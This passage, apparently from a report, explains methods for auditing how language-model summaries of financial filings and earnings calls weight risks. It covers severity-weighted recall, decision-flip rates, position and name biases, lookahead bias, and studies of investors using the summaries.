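Summaries A and B of the invented filing have the same recall, but *severity-weighted recall* can distinguish them. The auditor weights each risk by severity and measures the share of the total weight that a summary covers. Suppose the two severe risks, the dominant customer and the loan covenant, each get a weight of 6 and the eight general risks each get 1. The total weight is 2 × 6 + 8 × 1 = 20.

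| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks listed | 0 | 2 |
| General risks listed | 5 | 3 |
| Recall | 5/10 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Severity-weighted recall | 5/20 = 25% | 15/20 = 75% |

The scores depend on who sets the weights. A lender might choose the weights above. An insurer that covers the company's buildings and legal costs might give 6 to natural disaster and litigation and 1 to everything else, including the customer and the covenant. Summary A would then score 75% and Summary B 25%.

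An analyst can choose between the summaries without weighting every risk, however. Both list the economic downturn, the loss of key staff and the cyberattack, so those three risks add the same amount to each score. Summary B scores higher if the customer and the covenant together outweigh litigation and natural disaster. Many analysts could judge that confidently even if they would struggle to put exact weights on all 32 risk factors in a typical large company's filing.

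Severity-weighted recall also measures only whether a risk appears, so Summary B would still score 75% if it mentioned the covenant in half a sentence at the end.

### Whether a summary changes the decision

An auditor can avoid weights by testing for decision flips, where a summary leads to a different decision than the full text. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on disclosures by S&P 100 companies from the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The sample contained 300 management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) sections from 10-Qs, the quarterly counterpart of the 10-K, and 297 earnings call transcripts. A language model compressed each text into exactly 20 bullet points, which together were between 4% and 5% of the original length.

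Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, played the investor. Each read either the full text or the summary and estimated the chances of three outcomes for the share over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). The researchers averaged three runs for each text and took the most likely outcome as the decision. They then calculated two measures:

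- Flip rate = documents whose decision changes ÷ all documents
- Total variation distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

The second measure detects shifts in probability that don't change the decision. In this made-up example, both summaries are equally far from the full text, but only the first changes the decision.

| | Bear | Neutral | Bull | Decision | Distance from full text |
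|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Bull | – |
| First summary | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Neutral | 0.15 |
| Second summary | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Bull | 0.15 |

The second summary raises the chance of a large loss from 10% to 25%. Someone reading for risk might care more about this increase than about the flip, so an auditor should report both measures.

When the judges reread the full text, their decisions changed for 7.0% of MD&A sections and 5.7% of calls. These rates are the baseline for the comparison. When they instead read summaries that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from a plain prompt asking for the 20 most material facts, their decisions changed for 31.5% of MD&A sections and 24.9% of calls. The average distance roughly tripled, from 0.050 to 0.153 for MD&A sections and from 0.041 to 0.128 for calls.

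Lee and colleagues tested four summarizing models, and all were at more than double the floor. Summaries of the same document by two models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. Some models' summaries pushed the judges towards bearish decisions and others towards bullish ones. On a subset of 150 documents, longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points reduced the distance, but the flip rate stayed well above the floor.

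### The facts that went missing

To find out what the summaries lost, Lee and colleagues had a model split each source into atomic facts and sort them into headline facts, context facts and boilerplate. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how a reader should interpret a headline fact, such as the fact that a single large order caused the rise. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections but only 9% of those in the summaries.

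One example comes from a Lockheed Martin earnings call. Management described the Golden Dome missile defence programme as an opportunity it could not yet quantify, and warned that it could not rule out further problems on older programmes. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. A second kept both qualifications. Gemini made a neutral decision after reading the full text or the second summary, but a bullish one after reading the first.

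The researchers then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Restoring context facts brought back the original decision in 37% of the MD&A cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts did so in 16% to 19%. Some decisions were presumably so close that any extra text could reverse them again, so the gap of about 20 points is a better estimate of the context's effect than the full 37%. The gap was smaller for earnings calls, at 33% for context facts against 19% to 27% for the others.

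In a risk section, the equivalent of a context fact might be that the lender has already waived the covenant, or that the dominant customer's contract has five years left. A checker that looks only for injected or missing risks would pass a summary that left out both facts.

### Remedies

Lee and colleagues compared several ways to compress the same texts.

| Method | Flips, MD&A | Flips, earnings calls |
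|---|---|---|
| No summary (full text reread) | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summarizing the text in chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Prompt to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Merging summaries by two models | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Agent that checks two summaries and picks one | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Deleting low-information words (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| Deleting low-information words (LongLLMLingua) | 43.0% | 40.8% |

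The agent gets two summaries, each written by a different model that was prompted to keep context. Where the summaries disagree, the agent searches the source and reads short passages around the matching words. It then picks the summary that overstates the source less. It can't edit either one, because editing tended to make the results worse in early trials.

Most of the improvement on MD&A sections came from the prompt to keep context. With Gemini as judge, the agent lowered the flip rate by only another 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from a 5.7-point improvement to a 3.7-point deterioration. On earnings calls, the results for that prompt and the plain one did not clearly differ under either judge. Even the best method changed about one decision in five.

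Unlike the plain prompt, the prompt to keep context also told the model that its summary would be used to make a bear, neutral or bull judgment and asked it to preserve the direction of the source. Some of the gain may therefore come from stating the purpose, an effect the next section covers, rather than from the instruction about context.

### What the flip rates leave open

No human analyst took part in these experiments. The judges and the main summarizing models are small or inexpensive and predate the latest releases, so the 31.5% figure may not apply to the best current models or to people. The experiments also left out risk sections. A bear, neutral or bull label may not work well for these sections, because they contain almost nothing but bad news and a judge might call every version bearish. An auditor could ask the judge for a different decision, such as whether to lend to the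 company and at what interest rate.

Using the flip rate also means treating the decision from the full text as the right one, and there is older evidence against that. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, had GPT-3.5 summarize MD&A sections and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. The summaries were about a quarter to a third as long as the originals and exaggerated their tone, whether positive or negative. Yet the tone of the summaries explained the share price reaction better than the tone of the originals did. The researchers suggest that companies hedge with cautious language that carries little information, which a summary can drop.

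This could be the same loss of qualifiers that Lee and colleagues observed, but with a different judgement about whether it matters. Their own evidence on outcomes is mixed. They tested the summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns, measuring how closely its ranking of companies matched the ranking by actual returns. The agent's summaries improved this measure by 8.3% over the full text and by 23.8% over plain summaries, which implies that plain summaries did about an eighth worse than the full text. Shortening the text can therefore help or harm a forecast, depending on what the summary drops.

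When space is short, a model reading risk disclosures may omit a lender's waiver as readily as a routine hedge. An auditor who finds that a conclusion has flipped should check which facts the reading omitted before calling the change an error.

### What a model keeps when space runs out

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) measured *salience*, the importance a model gives to a piece of information, by varying the length of summaries. Thirteen models summarized the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. Because a shorter limit forces a model to leave more out, information has high salience if it remains in the 10-word summary and low salience if it appears only in the 200-word one.

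To track the information, the researchers had a model write questions that summaries of that type of document typically answer, such as which treatment a medical trial tested. A model then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into atomic claims. A question's score is the share of those claims that a summary supports. If the full answer contains four claims and a 50-word summary supports three, the score is 0.75.

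When a model summarized the same document repeatedly, its choices about which claims to include were fairly stable, with agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. But the models' choices matched human priorities poorly. Eighteen specialists rated the importance of the questions, and the average rank correlation between their ratings and the models' choices was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for summaries built from randomly selected text. The models' direct ratings of the questions matched the specialists' ratings better in some cases, up to 0.53 for GPT-4o, but corresponded only loosely to what the same models put in their summaries. A later section discusses the separate problem of models' accounts of their own priorities.

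The specialists also disagreed with one another. Their average correlation was 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.26 for related-work sections of computational linguistics papers and 0.16 for astrophysics discussion sections. The researchers suggest that the first two have established conventions about what a summary should contain. They did not test financial documents, and all 13 models are now old.

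An auditor could still use the method on a risk section without asking anyone to rank the risks. If the model drops the dominant customer from its 100-word summary of the invented filing but keeps the change in tax law even at 20 words, the auditor has a specific choice to question. The method also shows more than a single summary does, because two models can list the same ten risks at 200 words and keep entirely different ones at 20.

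### A guarantee about labelled importance

If users can say which sentences matter, a statistical method can limit how often a summary drops too many of them. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. Its summaries are extractive, made up of sentences copied from the source.

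The user picks two numbers. The first, β, is the share of important sentences a summary must keep, and the second, α, is the share of summaries that may fail to do so. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, at least 80% of summaries should keep at least 80% of the important sentences. The method then works as follows:

1. People mark the important sentences in about 100 documents.
2. A model gives every sentence an importance score.
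3. For each document, software finds the highest cut-off score that would still keep 80% of the marked sentences.
4. It sorts these 100 cut-offs and takes the 20th lowest.
5. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above that cut-off.

The reasoning depends on the new document being *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning it could just as well have been any of them. Its unknown ideal cut-off is then equally likely to fall in any of the 101 gaps between and around the 100 known cut-offs. The chance that it falls below the 20th lowest is 20/101, or 19.8%, so the summary meets the target 80.2% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the importance scores are poor, but poor scores make the summaries longer.

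Experts had marked only 10% of sentences in the researchers' collection of earnings calls as important. Even with the best scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method kept 63% of sentences at these settings. When the researchers instead told GPT-4o mini to write a summary that retained a given share of the important information, the summaries were much shorter, but only 55% to 70% of them met a target that 80% should have met.

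For risk sections, the method's main weakness is that it counts every marked sentence equally. Suppose an analyst marks five sentences in the invented filing, including one on the covenant. A summary that drops only the covenant sentence keeps four out of five and passes at β = 0.8. Setting β to 1 would prevent this but would make summaries even longer. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest guaranteeing a share of the total importance weight instead, which would be severity-weighted recall, but they leave that to future work.

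The guarantee also covers documents on average, not any particular filing. It can fail if companies change how they draft their risk factors, or if an auditor labels manufacturers' filings and then applies the cut-off to banks' filings. The guarantee is also relative to the labels. The researchers give the example of a doctor and a hospital administrator who need different things from the same notes. They propose that each label their own documents and get their own cut-off. A lender and an insurer could do the same with risk disclosures.

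### Position in the text

A risk may also gain or lose emphasis because of where it appears in a filing. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, had Claude 2 and GPT-4 summarize the MD&A sections of 1,000 10-Ks. About a third of the summary sentences were similar enough to a sentence in the filing to be traced to it. More than 60% of the traceable content in GPT-4's summaries came from the first fifth of the section, and less than 10% came from the middle.

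That could be a sensible choice, because an MD&A begins with an overview. Cao and colleagues therefore shuffled the paragraphs and ran the models again. Claude 2 now drew evenly on all parts of the shuffled text but still favoured paragraphs that had originally come first, so it seems to have recognized their content. GPT-4 continued to favour the beginning, even though the paragraphs there were now arbitrary. (The GPT-4 result rests on 100 shuffled reports.)

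When newer models answer questions, they are much less affected by where the answer appears in the input. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with more than 20 points for GPT-3.5 in earlier research. Models that reason at length before answering were even less affected by position.

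Unlike a question, a request for a summary doesn't tell the model what to look for. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, with each set in all six possible orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest, and it was not statistically significant on separate measures of shared wording and factual consistency.

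The size of any such effect also depends on the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4's bias toward one position varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and the amount of text the two sources shared. The prompt's description of a source changed the answers about four times as much as the source's position did. An auditor should therefore test the exact prompt that produced the reading.

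The order in which summaries are presented can also distort the audit. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to choose one summary, swapping the order reversed their preference in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. An auditor who asks a model which of two summaries has better emphasis should ask again with the order reversed, and disregard the preference if it changes.

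### Four tests that need no agreed ranking

Shuffling works as a test because the auditor knows how it should affect the reading without knowing how important any risk is. Other controlled changes to a filing have the same advantage.

| Change to the filing | How the reading should respond | Nearest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the risks | Emphasis stays the same | Shuffled MD&A sections |
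| Change only a severity figure, such as 60% to 6% | The risk loses emphasis | Altered financial news |
| Swap the company's name | Emphasis stays the same, if the reading should rely only on the filing | Japanese earnings reports with and without the name |
| Plant a severe risk late in the text | It gets as much emphasis as it would near the start | Passages planted in risk sections, to test detection |

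Only the first of these tests has a close precedent on US annual reports, and that precedent covered the MD&A. In each test, the auditor should also run the model several times on the unaltered filing. If the ranking of risks changes between those runs, the same amount of change after an edit can't be attributed to the edit.

The original order of a risk section carries some information about importance, so a model can reasonably give it some weight. A fairer reordering test would shuffle the risks only within each heading and correct references such as "as described above". The dominant customer should keep its place in the summary after the shuffle, because a customer that provides 60% of revenue is just as important in the fifth paragraph as in the first.

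To test how emphasis responds to severity, an auditor could set the customer's share of revenue at 6%, 20%, 40% and 60% in four copies of the filing. The emphasis should never fall as the share rises, and the auditor can check this without deciding how much emphasis each figure deserves. The figure has to change everywhere it appears, or the model may respond to the contradiction. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) contains 1,826 pairs of financial news paragraphs in which one version has a small edit, such as an altered number or a reversed direction. The pairs show how small the edits can be, although the paper uses them to test whether a model can detect misinformation without seeing the original, not to measure emphasis.

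Rewriting a longer passage is riskier than changing a single number, because a model asked to change one thing may also change another. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes using a second instance of the model to compare the original and altered call transcripts and flag invented figures or false statements. When only a number is changed, ordinary text-comparison software is enough to check the edit.

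### Why a company's name is harder to remove

What a model learned about a company in training may affect how it reads the company's filing. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) measured this effect with passages on performance from Japanese earnings reports. Seven models scored each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without it. The bias is the score with the name minus the score without it.

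Names also matter when a model has only figures to work with. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), a model picked the 20 most attractive shares from about 500 companies using measures such as profit margins and debt. Revealing the companies' ticker symbols changed 7 of the 20 picks on average, although the figures were identical.

A company's name can carry information a careful reader would use, so such a change is not necessarily an error. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs suggest deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest cost control at a profitable technology company. The researchers replaced names, figures and other identifying details in earnings calls with placeholders and had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. Its scores predicted downgrades better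 from the original text than from the anonymised text. The model could not have remembered the outcomes, because the calls took place after its training data ended.

Wu and colleagues also asked the model to score ten credit-risk factors and quote its evidence for each. About 59% of the lost predictive power came from cases where the model cited the same passage but gave it a different score, and the other 41% from cases where it chose different evidence or found none. The model can therefore weigh evidence wrongly even when its quotations pass a check. Keeping the figures or the names of companies and people recovered more of the loss than keeping place names or other details.

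An auditor must decide in advance whether a reading may draw on outside knowledge. If it should report only what the filing contains, any consistent change in the reading after the company's name is swapped is a fault. If the user wants an informed opinion, the same change might be legitimate. The swap should use an invented name and leave the figures alone, because replacing a pump maker's name with a bank's would create a filing that makes no sense. The model may still recognize the company. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes checking for this by showing a model the altered text and asking it to guess the company.

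### Planting a severe risk

The closest precedent for the fourth test is Gun's search for planted shocks. The models in that search were told what to look for, so it doesn't show how much space they would have given a planted passage in a general summary.

An auditor could test emphasis by inserting the covenant passage near the start of one copy of a filing, in the middle of another and at the end of a third, then asking the model for the same ordinary summary of each. If the covenant is the second item in the first summary but is missing from the third, whether the lender learns about it depends on where it appears in the filing. The passage should match the style of the surrounding text so that it doesn't stand out, and it must not contradict the rest of the filing, as it would if the company reported having no debt.

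### If weighting has no right answer

An auditor can check whether a summary's emphasis changes for a bad reason, even if there is no correct amount of emphasis. Some people would argue that without a correct amount, nobody can audit emphasis. The disagreement among the specialists in the salience study gives that argument some support, as does the disagreement between the lender and the insurer about how much the covenant matters. But neither the lender nor the insurer has a reason to change priorities when someone shuffles paragraphs. If a summary drops the covenant only because of the shuffling, both can reject the method that produced it.

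Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. A simple program that ranks risks by the largest percentage in each passage could pass all four. Reordering the risks or renaming the company wouldn't change its ranking. It would move the customer down if the customer's share of revenue fell from 60% to 6%, and it would find a planted risk with a high percentage anywhere in the text. But it would also rank a supplier of 70% of the company's packaging above a customer that provides 60% of its revenue, and it would put the covenant last if the covenant passage contained no percentage.

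To reject that program, an auditor needs someone's judgment about which risks matter. Several lenders could independently weight the risks in a sample of filings, and the auditor could measure how much they agree before scoring any model against their weights. If they agree about the covenant but not about cyberattacks, the auditor can judge a model's weighting of the covenant but not of cyberattacks. The auditor would need a separate panel to judge readings for the insurer.

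## Judging readings by later outcomes and by use in practice

An auditor could try to judge emphasis without a panel by collecting many readings and checking whether the companies whose readings stressed a risk later ran into more trouble. For example, lenders on a panel may disagree about how much a loan covenant matters, but the auditor can later check whether the company breached it. Accounting researchers have tested companies' own risk sections against share prices in this way, and economists now do the same with model readings. Most of the economists' tests use earnings calls, so they apply to the 10-K only by analogy.

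### Risk scores and share price volatility

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *From Transcripts to Insights*, had GPT-3.5 read 69,969 call transcripts from 4,983 companies, dated January 2018 to March 2023. The model wrote two texts about each company's political, climate and AI-related risks. For the *risk summary*, the prompt told it to use only the transcript and make no judgments. For the *risk assessment*, the prompt asked for judgments and allowed the model to draw on its general knowledge. The researchers then turned each text into a score:

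Exposure = words in the model's text ÷ words in the transcript

A 70-word assessment of a 7,000-word call scores 0.01, close to the median for political risk. If the model finds nothing, it outputs "NA" and the score is zero.

Kim and colleagues tested whether these scores predicted the volatility implied by option prices in the next quarter, and how much the share price moved in the weeks after the call compared with the year before. For 2018 to 2021, political and climate scores predicted both, after allowing for company size, industry and date. They also predicted volatility better than an older method that counts political or climate phrases near words such as "risk". When the researchers put summary and assessment scores in the same regression, the assessment scores provided most of the information about volatility.

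The effects are small. A one-standard-deviation rise in the political assessment score is associated with a rise of 0.04 standard deviations in implied volatility and 0.06 in the other measure. Correlations this small may help an investor who holds hundreds of shares, but they can't show that any single statement in a reading is correct.

The scores also predicted what companies did next. A one-standard-deviation rise in the political score was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point rise in the probability that the company would lobby in the following quarter, and the same rise in the AI score with a 2.4-point rise in the probability of an AI patent filing. These results support the scores, but they also show a problem with judging readings by outcomes, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if the company acts on the risk and prevents the harm.

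### Better predictions from less faithful readings

In a 2018 call, analysts asked SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, about selling handsets and phone contracts together. Regulators in several countries were debating such bundles, but nobody on the call explicitly mentioned political risk, so the phrase-counting method gave the call a score of zero. GPT-3.5 identified the possible separation of the two businesses as a regulatory risk, which put the company near the top of the ranking. For another company, the climate summary contained only "NA", while the assessment listed heavy energy use, electronic waste and a potentially high carbon footprint.

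A good analyst might add the same points, but a faithfulness check would count them as injections. If the model that wrote Summary A of the invented filing added foreign currency losses based on the company's sales abroad, the summary could predict the company's future better and still misreport the filing.

Oh (2024), in *Discussion of Kim, Muhn, and Nikolaev (2024)*, points out that a model may beat older methods because it processes the transcript better or because it knows more than the transcript contains. Comparing summaries with assessments only partly separates these explanations, because some assessments connected remarks from different parts of the same call. The summary prompt discouraged such connections, but they required little outside knowledge. Oh also warns that a score based on length may miss much of what the text means. For example, a long assessment of a minor risk scores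 higher than a short assessment of a serious one.

Newer models differ in what they score as political risk. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked seven of them to score 1,946 calls from 2024 using only the text, and to return zero if it contained no explicit reference to the risk. Two models gave zero to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five found some political risk in 12% to 42%. On a Best Buy call about import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave 0.75 and Alibaba's gave zero, although both cited the tariff discussion. The researchers didn't repeat the volatility test, but a model that gives zero for every call can't predict differences in volatility, even if it is following its instructions literally.

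Disagreement between the models did not significantly predict confusion among investors, whether measured by the later spread of analysts' forecasts, the size of their errors, trading volume or volatility. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a passage is ambiguous to investors just because models score it differently.

### When the model already knows what happened

Most outcome tests use old documents, because the researcher needs to know what happened next. The model's training data may also include those outcomes. This can cause *lookahead bias*, in which a prediction uses information that did not exist at the time. The risk covers everything before the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data ends.

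Sarkar and Vafa (2024) tested Llama 2, now an old model, in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. They gave it the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19" did not exist when the calls took place, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers when the prompt told the model to consider only information up to the date of the call, and in 12.2% without that instruction.

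An auditor would easily spot "COVID-19" in a reading of a 2019 document, but a shift in emphasis is harder to see because any one answer about pandemics, disease outbreaks or supply chains could pass for a sensible warning. The model mentioned these topics in 26.6% of its answers about 2020, compared with 19.7% when it predicted 2019 risks from calls a year earlier.

Removing the company's name doesn't reliably prevent a model from identifying the company. GPT-4 identified it in 70% of the call extracts from which Sarkar and Vafa had deleted the name, and in 61% when they had also deleted mentions of its products.

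Models recall some outcomes better than others. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a model that was asked whether Amazon's capital spending rose in the third quarter of 2020. The model had no transcript or financial data, but it gave a probability of about 0.97. However, the paper's measure of recall, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.2 for 96.3% of the earnings calls from before the cutoff. The risk of recall seems greatest for famous companies and dramatic years, which researchers are also likely to choose as examples.

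Lookahead bias doesn't explain all of the models' success either. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before each test year with models whose training data runs past it. In one pair, a strategy based on news headlines returned 28.3 basis points without the later training data and 33.0 with it.

### One added sentence

Telling the model how its answer will be used can make the problem worse. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o-mini score the business sentiment in earnings calls by S&P 500 companies from −1 to 1. They used two prompts, identical except that one had an extra sentence saying the score would later help predict the company's share returns for the month.

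For each month from January 2022 to December 2024, the researchers measured the difference in return between the 20% of companies with the highest scores and the 20% with the lowest. The model's knowledge cutoff, 1 October 2023, fell within this period.

| Average monthly difference in return | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Purpose not stated | 1.069% | 2.239% |
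| Gain from stating the purpose | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

The gain almost disappeared after the cutoff, although both sets of scores still predicted returns. If the sentence had made the model a better reader, the gain should have continued. Cao and colleagues conclude that the stated purpose led the model to shift its scores towards outcomes it had learned about in training. The period after the cutoff is only 15 months, but they found the same pattern when GPT scored competition to predict earnings, and when Gemini 2.5, which has a later cutoff, scored sentiment.

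GPT-5's written reasoning shows how this can happen. The researchers asked the model to score First Republic Bank for April 2023, shortly before regulators seized the bank on 1 May. When the prompt stated the purpose of the score, the model's reasoning mentioned the coming failure and it gave −0.55. When the prompt left the purpose out, the model kept to the cautious but constructive tone of the call and gave 0.3. A test based on outcomes would rate −0.55 as the better score, even though the model reached it using an event that no investor could have read about in April.

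The effect appears even when the prompt doesn't state the purpose. Cao and colleagues placed a short exchange about whether sentiment predicts returns before the neutral prompt, and the effect was about as large as with the explicit sentence (0.71 compared with 0.68 on their regression measure). When they kept the explicit sentence but told the model to check its own score for hindsight and correct it, the effect fell by about 45%, to 0.37.

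They advise withholding the purpose whenever feasible. That is awkward for risk readings, because a lender and an insurer need different emphasis and the model can't provide it without knowing who the reader is. A prompt could name the risks a lender cares about without mentioning any outcome the reading should predict. The auditor could then run the prompt with and without the description of the lender on filings published after the model's training cutoff, whose outcomes the model can't recall. The same check would work for Lee and colleagues' prompt to keep context, which also stated a purpose.

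### Prediction and measurement need different evidence

Ludwig and colleagues separate two uses of a model that are often confused when it is tested against outcomes. One is *prediction*, where the researcher forecasts something outside the text, such as a share return. The forecast can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produced it, but a fair test requires that the model was not trained on any of the test data. The safest design is to test a model with fixed, published weights on documents that appeared after its release.

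Sarkar and Vafa recommend reporting results from before and after the model's training cutoff separately, but warn that the comparison is indirect. Returns may be easier to predict in one period than in the other. A model could therefore do equally well in both periods and still have lookahead bias in the first.

In a *measurement* problem, the researcher wants to know what the text expresses, as a careful expert reader would record it. Here the correct answer is the expert's, so the researcher needs a validation sample. Ludwig and colleagues use it to correct the model's errors as well as to count them. For a simple percentage, the correction works like this:

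Corrected share = model's share in all filings + (readers' share − model's share in the validation sample)

Suppose a model flags a covenant risk in 30% of 5,000 filings. In a random sample of 200 of those filings, the model flags the risk in 28%, while trusted readers find it in 34%. The corrected estimate for all the filings is 30% + (34% − 28%) = 36%. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which of the other 4,800 readings are wrong, so an investor who relies on a single summary gains little from it.

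A reading meant to report what a filing contains is a measurement, and a good forecasting record can't replace the validation sample. A score for how likely a company is to default is a prediction, and its seller should be able to show results on companies that couldn't have been in the model's training data. Many commercial products probably combine the two, so an auditor would have to test the measurement and the prediction separately.

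Even for predictions, outcomes are slow to settle disputes about severity. The two analysts who put the chance of losing the invented company's main customer at 10% and 1% would both expect the customer to stay this year, so neither is refuted if it does. Among 100 similar companies, the first would expect about ten such losses and the second about one, so the auditor would need many comparable cases to tell whose estimate was closer. The risks an investor most needs to hear about are specific ones, for which there are few comparable companies.

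### What happens when people use the summaries

Studies of summaries in use avoid some of these problems by observing investors and analysts instead of judging old texts. Ko, Gao and Leung (2026), in *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?*, examined the market after Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of earnings calls. They report preliminary evidence that analysts' average forecasts became less accurate and individual forecasts spread further apart, especially for large companies.

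The wider spread is surprising, since analysts who read the same summary might be expected to think more alike. The summaries may have saved time that analysts then used in different ways, or something else may have changed in the same period. The researchers did not measure the summaries' accuracy, so their result can't show that omissions caused the errors.

Evidence from China points the other way. Da, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied companies with shares in both mainland China and Hong Kong, where the mainland shares often cost more. After AI tools became available to mainland investors, this premium fell for companies with large overseas operations relative to companies focused on China. The tools seem to have helped investors take in foreign news. Taking in foreign news is a different task from summarizing one company's disclosure, so both results may be right.

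*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect because it reports a field experiment. During online conference calls, investors received AI summaries of some companies' annual reports. They asked those companies 46% more questions than they asked the companies in the control group. The additional interest seems valuable, particularly because more of the questions came from less experienced investors.

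The questions also followed the topics in the summaries more closely. If a summary left out the covenant, investors might spend the call asking about the risks it listed, and management would have less reason to mention the covenant. An error of emphasis could therefore affect what a company discloses next. Many small investors may not face this problem yet, since CUHK Business School in Hong Kong reports that they rarely use AI to summarize filings.

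### A practitioner's list of omissions

FutureSearch's *How to Analyze 10-K Filings With LLMs (Without Getting Fooled)* describes using model summaries to forecast the finances of S&P 500 companies. The summaries seemed excellent at first, but closer reading showed they gave more weight to business descriptions and strategy statements. They did not reliably include seven kinds of information the forecaster needed.

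| Information | Found in, out of 50 companies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results by business segment | 22 | Qualcomm's licensing margin is 71%, but its faster-growing chip business earns 30% |
| Targets compared with results | 19 | Truist aimed for a return of 18% to 20% and achieved 12.3% |
| Trends in customer or supplier concentration | 18 | Apple's share of Skyworks' revenue rose from 58% to 69% in two years |
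| Legal exposure with amounts | 15 | Universal Health Services faced $180 million in verdicts and about 40 similar claims |
| Cash flow | 14 | Supermicro's revenue grew 110% while its operations consumed $2.5 billion |
| Regulatory limits with dates or amounts | 12 | An Alliant Energy subsidiary can't raise base rates until late 2029 |
| Reserves and insurance | 11 | Universal Health Services' self-insurance reserves rose from $25 million to $79 million |

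The counts measure how often the filings contained useful information of each kind, not how often a model left it out. FutureSearch judged usefulness against its own forecasts, with a model's help, rather than against later results. The list is one practitioner's account, so it is better for deciding what to test than for estimating an error rate.

Much of this information comes from the accounts or the MD&A, so a model could read Item 1A perfectly and report that Skyworks depends on Apple, but still miss that the dependence is growing. FutureSearch recommends a separate prompt for each kind of information, and an auditor could also use those prompts as a checklist for omissions. FutureSearch also tells the model to skip boilerplate risk factors unless they are new or much longer than before. This saves time, but the model could omit a serious risk whose wording never changes.

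### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies can change their writing once they know that software reads it. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020), by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang, found that the more often programs downloaded a company's filings, the easier those filings were for software to process. After two researchers published a list of negative financial words in 2011, companies with more machine downloads also began to avoid the words on it.

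Avoiding listed words should work less well against a language model, which can recognize bad news phrased differently. But Bloomberg Government reported that some companies are already adapting to language models too. An auditor could test whether softer wording affects a model's reading by rewriting a risk factor in softer language, keeping every fact, and checking whether the model gives it less emphasis. Validation samples will also become outdated, because a model that read 2024 filings accurately may do worse on later filings that companies wrote with such models in mind.

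*Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* (Lin, 2025) is a registered trial that could show how managers react to questions that appear to come from an AI. It covers about 2,700 online earnings conferences in China, where investors type questions and managers answer in public. Each company receives the same four questions, written either in ordinary language or in a robotic style with tags that suggest an AI sent them. The plan is to compare the two styles by how often managers reply, the tone of their answers, and the tone of the companies' later mandatory reports. The registry entry describes the design but reports no results.

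Companies are also using AI to write disclosures. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*, a trade article, reports that up to 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024 was AI-generated. The researcher writing for Esade warns that if investors come to expect less specific risk sections, they may stop putting effort into them. Fewer people would then notice when a model's reading was wrong.

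### Duties of firms that supply summaries

In the United States, the duties of a firm that supplies AI summaries depend mainly on what kind of firm it is. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, reminded them in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Those rules require a broker's communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and prohibit leaving out a material fact if the omission would make the communication misleading. A broker is therefore responsible for a summary it sends to clients even if a model wrote it.

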